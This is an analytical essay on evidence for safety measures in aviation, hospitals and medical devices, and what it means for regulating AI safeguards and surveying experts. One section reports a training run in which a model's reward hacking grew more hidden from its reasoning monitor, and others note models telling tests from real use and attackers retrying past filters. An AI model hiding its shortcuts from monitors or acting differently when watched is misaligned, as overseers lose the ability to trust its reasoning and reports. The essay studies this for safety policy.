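Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA a report of something that went wrong or looked dangerous. NASA is a suitable recipient because it cannot punish anyone. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. Many of NASA's analysts are former pilots or controllers. The analysts then return the part of the form with the sender's name to the sender, remove other identifying details and destroy the original.

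People who report their own mistakes also get limited immunity. The FAA may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the breach was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) reproduces, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

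Pilots evidently value this immunity. When the FAA proposed to narrow it in 1979, the president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told Congress that removing it would harm safety. People sent 106,087 reports in 2023, although some may have done so more for the immunity than to help others.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received almost 2.1 million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on the alerts. In one 2023 case, a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed aircraft circling in opposite directions at the same holding point. The FAA promised to correct the charts. Correcting them would remove a hazard, but nobody can say whether it would prevent a collision.

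NASA's briefing counts reports, alerts and corrections, but not accidents avoided. A fair comparison would be hard to make because the system has covered the whole country since 1976 and accidents fell over the same decades for many other reasons. The best support for the system comes from particular cases, such as the pilots' reports that led CAST to reduce unnecessary terrain warnings. NASA (2017) describes the system modestly, as a way to learn, notice weak signals of trouble and generate hypotheses.

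### Why more reports can mean more harm or less

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 5% of them, or 50. The next year they file 80 reports. The manager can't tell from that count alone whether incidents rose or fell. There could have been 1,600 incidents with 5% still reported, a 60% rise, or 800 with 10% reported, a 20% fall.

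A falling number of reports is equally ambiguous. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) points out that staff may have stopped reporting a problem because it went away or because they got used to it. Incident reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft.

Nobody can judge a reporting system by its own reports. Evaluators have to count the harm some other way, for example by reading a random sample of patients' notes or watching staff at work.

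### What hospitals copied from aviation

Many health services set up incident reporting systems after 1999, when an influential American report on medical error urged them to learn from other industries. Staff in England filed 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, of which about 1% concerned severe harm or death. One estimate put the time spent filing reports at the equivalent of 1,184 full-time health service employees.

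Macrae, a psychologist who has studied airline safety, argues that hospitals copied airlines' incident databases but not the more important part, the investigators who follow up the reports. Airlines had investigated serious incidents thoroughly for decades and used reports mainly to prompt investigations. He writes that hospitals "collect too much and do too little." Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national database he describes, and hospitals learn very little from another report of an ordinary fall. He adds that airline staff usually report incidents to an independent safety team that answers to the board, whereas hospital staff often report them to their own manager, who may not want to pass on bad news.

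Researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 incident reports from general practice in England and Wales replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They agreed that the aim should not be to collect more reports, but saw promise in asking specific groups to report specific problems.

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding incidents, and none of the methods was clearly best. In one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that were recorded in patients' notes. In an Australian intensive-care unit, however, reports included equipment faults and near misses that the notes left out.

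The other 35 studies examined what changed as a result of reporting. Nearly all described corrections to procedures, but few measured whether patients were harmed less. Some of those that did had to rely on the incident reports themselves to measure harm. A secure hospital in Wales changed its staffing after reports showed when violence was most common, and staff then reported significantly fewer incidents. Violence is hard to overlook, so the improvement may well be real. An American hospital group recorded a 26% fall in deaths, adjusted for how ill patients were, in the years after it introduced reporting. It was also running many other safety projects and acknowledged that it could not attribute the fall to reporting alone.

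Reporting looked more useful when everyone agreed on what to report and someone had the power to act. Between 1969 and 2002, US regulators took 75 drug products off the market for safety reasons, and reports of suspected reactions also led to many new label warnings. Australian doctors prescribed much less of the antibiotic flucloxacillin after reports linked it to liver damage. Blood transfusion services, which define their incidents precisely, also had some success with reporting.

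Hospital staff are less enthusiastic about incident reporting than its official support suggests. Doctors often see the systems as a tool of management and fear that a report could be used against them in court. In one study, most staff surveyed believed that nobody investigated the incidents they reported. They may have been right, since *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites earlier research in which only 3% of processed reports contained a written recommendation for preventing a repeat. The paper also describes the effect of reporting on practice as often minor.

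AI experts who cite aviation in support of incident reporting are repeating an argument that persuaded hospitals about 25 years ago. The hospitals' experience is a reason to expect less from a reporting requirement alone. It is weaker evidence about the well-run system that the AI survey told respondents to imagine, in which a competent regulator receives the reports. Such a system would very probably find hazards that companies now keep to themselves, as United did in 1974. It is still unclear how much harm incident reporting prevents in aviation or would prevent in AI.

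### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals need to pass an inspection to receive payments from Medicare. They can be inspected by a state agency or pay a private organisation to accredit them, and about three-quarters choose accreditation. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, inspects hospitals without notice every 18 to 36 months.

Most research on accreditation has asked people what they think of it. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015) describes an earlier search that found 56 articles, the vast majority questionnaire studies of staff, patients and others. Respondents' opinions were positive overall. A Cochrane review of outside inspections found only two studies rigorous enough to include, and these did not support a firm conclusion.

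*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by state agencies. It used records of 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery.

| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
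| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The difference in deaths among medical patients missed only the strict significance threshold they had set because they were testing several outcomes. If accreditation caused that difference, it prevented about one death for every 250 medical patients.

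There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The state-inspected hospitals were smaller, more often rural and less likely to have an intensive-care unit. The researchers adjusted for size and location, but some of the advantage of being large and wealthy probably remained. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that hospitals with more resources are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and that "we've put a lot of faith and resources into accreditation" (Advisory Board, 2018).

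The study also can't measure the effect of inspection itself, because it compares private accreditation with government inspection, and inspectors visited both groups. The table could look the same even if both kinds of inspection prevented many deaths.

Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. He counted 170 published studies with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four went against it. But this count gives weak and strong studies equal weight. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) focused on patient outcomes and also found mostly favourable results, with 15 studies reporting a benefit and five reporting none.

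Two more recent studies reached different results, perhaps because their designs differed. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020) compared South Korean hospitals before and after accreditation and found that fewer patients died of heart attacks and strokes after it. But treatment of both diseases may have been improving everywhere, as hospital care did in Britain during the Safer Patients Initiative. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a time series with a comparison group and found no significant overall gain. Deaths in hospital rose after accreditation, and the researchers could not explain why.

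### Deaths during inspection weeks

Unannounced visits allow a cleaner test. Patients don't choose a hospital based on whether inspectors are there, so those admitted during an inspection should closely resemble those admitted just before or after it. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes how Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared inspection weeks with the three weeks on either side at 1,984 American hospitals.

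Among patients admitted during a hospital inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted at other times. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.22 points. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections. Inspections seem to save a few lives while they last, but the effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

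It is also unclear how inspections lower deaths. Infections and most of the other safety measures that inspectors look at were no better in inspection weeks. Barnett and colleagues suggest that doctors and nurses pay closer attention when observed, the same Hawthorne effect that may have improved results in the first surgical checklist study. If so, the visit helped more than the standards did. The study can't detect any lasting benefit of accreditation, because such a benefit would lower deaths equally in all seven weeks.

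*Randomized Regulation* reports an experiment in Kenya with all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. Researchers grouped the facilities into 273 local markets, some of which were randomly assigned to new minimum standards for patient safety, enforced by government inspectors who could recommend closure. Facilities in those markets complied with more of the safety measures. Compliance is only a proxy for patient safety, but this is firm evidence that inspectors with real powers can change what clinics do.

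Inspections can improve health even when safety isn't their purpose. Ding, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *From Gray Income to Maternal and Infant Health Gains*, studied anti-corruption inspections that reached hospitals in a Chinese province at different times. The health of mothers and babies improved significantly after the inspections. Admissions also rose, so part of the benefit may have come from treating more patients.

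### Audited airlines

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) runs an audit for airlines, the Operational Safety Audit, and airlines that pass go on a register. IATA (2026) calculated that registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for unregistered airlines. Most of these accidents killed nobody, since the definition includes costly damage, such as from a tail scraping the runway. IATA presents the gap as evidence that its audit and similar frameworks are effective.

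The two groups of airlines differ in much more than the audit. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025 and jets had 1.03, so the type of aircraft an airline flies matters a great deal. We can use flight counts to estimate how much of the gap this might explain. IATA attributes 30 of the year's 51 accidents to registered airlines. The other airlines had 21 accidents at a rate of 2.55 per million flights, so they made about 8.2 million flights. Turboprops made about 3.7 million flights across all airlines.

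If the audit had no effect and unregistered airlines made every turboprop flight, the accident rate would be about 2.4 per million for unregistered airlines and about 1.0 for registered ones. That is almost the gap IATA found. But some registered airlines fly turboprops too, so the type of aircraft probably explains only part of the difference. Turboprops may also have more accidents partly because fewer of their operators have passed an audit, in which case this calculation overstates the effect of aircraft type.

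Regional differences also complicate the comparison. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.16. Runways, weather and air traffic control vary between regions, as do the airlines themselves. Airlines that expect to fail the audit may also never apply, in which case registered airlines would be safer on average even if the audits did nothing to improve safety.

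Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether audits make airlines safer. By IATA's measure, the risk of death was lower for its members than for the whole industry in 2025 (0.07 against 0.17 per million flights) but higher in 2024 (0.08 against 0.06). A better test would follow airlines for several years before and after their first audit and compare them with similar airlines that joined the register later.

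For AI, this evidence supports the claim that outsiders with access and authority can change how an organisation behaves, but it doesn't show whether audits would prevent much harm. The American hospital comparison has little bearing on that question, because an AI company without an auditor might have no inspector at all. The benefit seen during inspection weeks is a reason for caution, because it depended on people knowing they were being watched. An auditor of an AI model faces a similar problem if the model can tell a test from real use.

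### Medical devices cleared by similarity or approved on evidence

Most new medical devices in the United States reach patients without a clinical trial. Under *510(k) clearance*, the manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often with laboratory tests. Devices in the highest risk class, such as implanted pacemakers, normally need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

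Medical experts have generally trusted approval more than clearance by similarity. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended phasing out the similarity route. Recall counts seemed to support this view. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012) cites a study of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, in which 80 of the devices (71%) had been cleared by similarity. *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* (2018) also found that most recalled products had been cleared that way, and took this as evidence that approved products are less likely to be recalled.

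This reasoning doesn't account for how many devices reach the market by each route. If about 99% do so because they are similar to existing devices, they should make up about 99% of recalls even if both groups are equally safe, so a share of 71% would be surprisingly low.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed every device that came to market by either route between 2008 and 2017. They too had expected the similarity route to be riskier.

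| | Cleared by similarity | Approved on clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious risks | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of all recalls | 97% | 3% |

After adjusting for time on the market, approved devices were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and their rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. The higher rates reflect which devices need approval and how closely they are studied, rather than any danger caused by approval. The FDA demands clinical evidence for these devices because they can do great harm if they fail, and it often requires manufacturers to keep studying them after approval, which uncovers more faults.

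Recall rates vary by kind of device, even among devices that took the same route to market. In Dubin and colleagues' data, 16.1% of radiology devices were recalled, compared with 2.6% of physical medicine devices. The FDA had cleared nearly all of these devices by similarity. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared by similarity had been recalled. A comparison of the two routes is therefore of little use unless the devices are alike.

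### A comparison that would isolate approval

For a time, the American system came close to providing such a comparison. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA let manufacturers submit 342 devices in the highest risk class by the similarity route, and it cleared 228 of them. Researchers could match these with approved devices of the same type and age, but the numbers are small. About 5.8% of approved devices have a recall of the most serious kind within nine years. If approval halved the risk for a given type of device, a study would need about 770 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.8% and 2.9%, by the same formula as for the pulse oximeter. Collecting that many would take 25 years at the recent rate of approvals.

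Recalls are also a poor proxy for harm. A recall may concern a faulty label or a faulty heart valve, and a dangerous device that nobody reports may never be recalled. Counting injuries among patients who received comparable devices would be better. If a rule change moved one type of device from the similarity route to the approval route but left a similar type where it was, researchers could compare how injuries changed in the two groups.

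Even that would miss part of the effect, because approval also keeps some devices from reaching patients. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA approved 78% of original applications based on clinical evidence. The other 22% might have included devices that would have injured people and others that would have saved lives. Manufacturers may also have abandoned weak products that they knew would fail. A list of recalls can't include any of these devices, or the patients who suffered while they waited for a good one. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* (2020) notes that the FDA allows itself up to 180 days to review an application and generally takes longer.

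Approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Dubin and colleagues cite research which found that only 27% of the studies supporting approved heart devices were randomised. US regulators approved the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX, without examining them under the conditions that later proved fatal.

The recall figures give no reason to change the AI experts' rating of assessments before release. They can't show that approval prevents harm, and the higher recall rate of approved devices is not evidence that it fails to. The trials of heart drugs and stroke filters provide a better argument for testing before wide use, because they corrected beliefs that doctors had based on proxy measures. That argument applies to AI only to the extent that an assessor can observe the harm, or something that reliably predicts it, before the model is released.

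## Tests of AI expectations and better ways to question experts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assessor can read this reasoning before the model is released. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a task, a monitor can catch it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes how training can undermine this safeguard. In a small training run that Google did not use for any product, a penalty for *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning.

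Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. By the end of training, words associated with hacking were 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged by those words would have seen a large improvement. But signs of hacking in its solutions had become 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

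In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but not that it caused the extra hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Google analysed the run afterwards, so there was no forecast to compare with the result.

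### Forecasts for programmers and laboratory novices

Two randomised trials of AI have recorded forecasts, but they measured how much AI helps people, not how well a safeguard works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, run at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

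| Source of estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. They never did the same task with and without AI, so they could not see the difference for themselves. Anaesthetists who used oximeters had the same difficulty.

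The slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because more programmers now refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. Doctors' confidence in the pulmonary artery catheter had obstructed a Canadian trial in a similar way.

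METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which everyone used AI but was randomly assigned a newer or an older model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Researchers could compare two versions of a safeguard in the same way without leaving anyone unprotected, but they would learn only which version was better, not how much either helped.

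Knowing about earlier errors may make people more cautious. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the programming trial.

The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast this outcome before the results were known, and the table gives the median forecasts.

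| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest and the virologists furthest off, although there were only 17 virologists. The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do in both groups. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. Pooling data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by about a third, with a margin of error from a 31% fall to a 135% rise. The virologists may therefore have judged the effect of AI at least as well as the superforecasters did. Experts who rank safeguards likewise need to judge how much difference each safeguard makes, which is a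 separate skill from judging how common the harm is.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Failed experiments may have given the AI users clearer feedback than the programmers got.

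AI looked more helpful in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The participants and tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason not to treat test scores as a measure of what people can do in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, so they measured part of the danger that such filters are meant to reduce. A filter can prevent only the harm that the blocked advice would have caused, so an expert who overestimates how much AI helps novices will tend to overestimate the value of a filter too. But the result is already old, and newer models may help novices more.

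### A delay with a modelled effect

Some figures for the effect of AI safeguards come from models rather than measurements. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it would delay training its next AI model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

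In the model, it works better for a company to wait 14 days before using each new AI model for its own AI research. If the company kept to this rule as AI research sped up, the rule would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

Nobody can check these numbers against events, because we will never see when the capabilities would have arrived without the delay. CAST's calculated 73% reduction in aviation risk had a similar weakness. But the model estimates the size of each effect, and a critic can change an assumption and see whether the ranking of the measures changes. A survey that reports only how many experts agree provides neither effect sizes nor assumptions to test. The model still estimates only days of delay, and how much harm a delay prevents depends on how people use the extra time.

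### What differs from medicine and aviation

Officials have to rely on judgement about AI mainly because there have been no catastrophes. Without them, experts also get no feedback on their judgement, which makes it less reliable than in medicine or aviation.

Rapid change also makes experts less reliable, since what they learned from last year's models may not hold for this year's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress is speeding up. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside experts have less information to judge by than METR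 had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the models are becoming harder to measure.

But researchers can deal with rapid change by repeating their tests, so no one has to rely on opinion for long. METR (2026) notes that companies released four new leading models during the biology trial. It proposes running trials of this kind about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model can be trusted. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but adding another model to such a trial costs little. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, so they will still need judgement between trials.

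AI safeguards also face people who deliberately look for ways around them, unlike aircraft terrain warnings, which deal with a hazard that doesn't adapt. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. A safeguard's measured effect can also shrink as attackers share what works, so experts who have seen only early attacks may overrate it.

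Attackers make past experience less reliable, but instead of guessing about them, developers can pay skilled testers to attack a safeguard both before and after release. They can also repeat an attack on software thousands of times in a day, which no airline can do with an engine failure at takeoff. Judgement is hardest to avoid in estimating how much a measured improvement in a safeguard would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

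### Cooke's method of weighting experts

If officials have to rely on judgement, they can at least check whose judgement has been accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, and researchers have used it to study the risks of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, among other subjects. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not.

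For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure.

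The method measures how far an expert departs from this pattern with the formula

R = 2N × [sum over the four parts of s × ln(s ÷ p)]

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a part and p is the share that should have (a part with no true values adds zero). The *accuracy score* is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an R at least this large by bad luck. A score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for the errors.

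Each expert also gets an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff. The organisers usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined answers the best score on the test questions.

Here are three imaginary experts who answered 20 test questions. The information scores are also invented, and the cutoff for accuracy is 0.05.

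| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the range (expected: 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| In the lower part (expected: 9) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| In the upper part (expected: 9) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Above the range (expected: 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy score | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Weight | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Expected risk reduction from a new safeguard | 15% | 10% | 50% |

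Ben's R, for example, is 40 × [0.2 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)], or about 1.8. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 62% of the time, so his errors are consistent with good calibration. He gets more weight than Ada because his ranges are narrower. Cleo gave the narrowest ranges of all, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside them.

The simple average of the three experts' expectations for the new safeguard would be a 25% reduction in risk, while the weighted average is 12%. A regulator that requires a reduction of at least 20% would adopt the safeguard if it used the simple average and reject it if it used the weighted one.

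The method has a fairly good record. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) re-examined 33 studies that had used it, setting weights with 80% of each study's test questions and checking them on the rest. The weighted answers scored better than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. A less favourable check by Robert Clemen in 2008 found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

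Weighting did better mainly because it gave more informative answers. In Colson and Cooke's analysis, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy scores were about a quarter lower. A regulator that worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

These checks also compare test questions only with other test questions, so they do not show that an expert who does well on them will be right about a catastrophe that nobody can observe. For AI safeguards, organisers could base test questions on unpublished results, such as how often testers broke a filter or how many companies kept a commitment. An expert might predict those results well and still misjudge whether audits prevent disasters. Cooke's method scores experts on calibration and narrow ranges, not ranking accuracy, so a survey meant to rank safeguards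 should also check whether experts put the tested ones in the right order.

Parry and colleagues tried a related idea without using Cooke's weights. They took the 15 forecasters who had done best on 12 questions about the biology trial and examined their forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. This group's median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But most of the disagreement remained, with the middle half of the group's forecasts running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range.

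### Asking for sizes, and for ordinary use

Researchers can improve a survey of safeguards without giving some experts' answers more weight than others', by asking each expert how large an effect they expect, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics. For a more common harm, they might ask, "If 1,000 people would otherwise lose money to AI voice fraud next year, how many would lose money with this safeguard?" Experts who think the safeguard would backfire can answer with a number above 1,000. Researchers can use the answers to rank the safeguards and to help judge whether each is worth its cost.

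Asking experts for a range as well as a single estimate helps a regulator choose between safeguards that look equally good. Suppose experts expect each of two safeguards to cut a risk by 10%, but the range is a 5% to 15% cut for one and a 20% increase to a 60% cut for the other. A regulator that can test a safeguard and withdraw it might learn more by trying the uncertain one. If it could not withdraw the safeguard, the one with the narrow range would be the safer choice.

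For catastrophes, it may help to break the question into steps. Suppose 60% of would-be attackers would use an AI model that a company runs on its own computers, a filter would stop 80% of them, and half of those it stopped would find no other way to do the same harm. The filter would then prevent 24% of the attacks (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5). Testers can estimate the 80%, so experts need to judge only the other two numbers. A reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it and recalculate.

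A survey should also ask separately about ideal and ordinary execution. Uuk and colleagues asked only about ideal execution. Suppose an expert expects a safeguard to cut a risk by 40% at companies that carry it out as designed and by 5% at the others, and thinks 30% of companies will carry it out as designed. If the companies contribute equally to the risk, the expected reduction is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%.

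Inspectors could check the 30% within a year or two, even if the harm never occurred. That check matters because experts can be poor judges of how well a plan will be carried out, as investigators were when they forecast recruitment for their own clinical trials. Surveys should therefore include people who would have to carry out the safeguard. Few such people took part in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

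### Recording forecasts and introducing safeguards in stages

Researchers who plan to test a safeguard should collect experts' forecasts before anyone knows the result, because experts can easily believe afterwards that they had expected it. METR found the recorded predictions for the biology trial a very useful reference point because they showed that the result had surprised most of the experts.

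Forecasters can also say in advance how a result would change their forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the biology trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a large epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. After learning the real result of the first trial, 26 of 65 people lowered their epidemic forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. If no plausible result would change an expert's opinion, that expert has little reason to wait for a trial, and a regulator would benefit from knowing that beforehand.

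To check how well experts rank safeguards, researchers need to test several, including some that the experts rated poorly. A panel guessing at random would put three safeguards in the correct order one time in six, and six safeguards one time in 720. If researchers test only the safeguards that experts favoured, they can learn whether those work but not whether the experts were right to reject the others.

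Regulators can produce some of these tests by introducing a safeguard in stages, with companies adopting it in random order, as the Norwegian surgical teams did with the checklist. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used differences in adoption timing to study AI coding tools at 718 companies. The tools made coding more productive, but the gain did not fully carry through to the companies' output, partly because colleagues had to spend longer reviewing the code. The companies chose when to adopt the tools, so differences between early and late adopters could still bias the comparison, a problem that random order would remove.

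Staged introduction is difficult to test in AI because only a few companies develop the most capable models, so chance differences between them could hide a moderate effect. For some safeguards, a company can partly solve this by randomising user accounts instead. It could give some accounts a stronger version first and keep the existing one for the rest, so no account would lose its protection against dangerous requests.

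Attackers can also distort the comparison by switching targets. Suppose two companies each face 100 successful attacks a year, and one adopts a safeguard. If attackers redirect 40 of those attacks to the other company and succeed there, the counts become 60 and 140. The protected company now has 57% fewer successful attacks than the unprotected one, but the total is still 200. Researchers therefore need to count harm across all the companies, not just compare those with and without the safeguard.

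A staged test is also of limited use if a developer can't reverse its decision to release a model. METR proposes regular trials for models that stay under the developer's control, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, so any test that might change the decision has to come before release.
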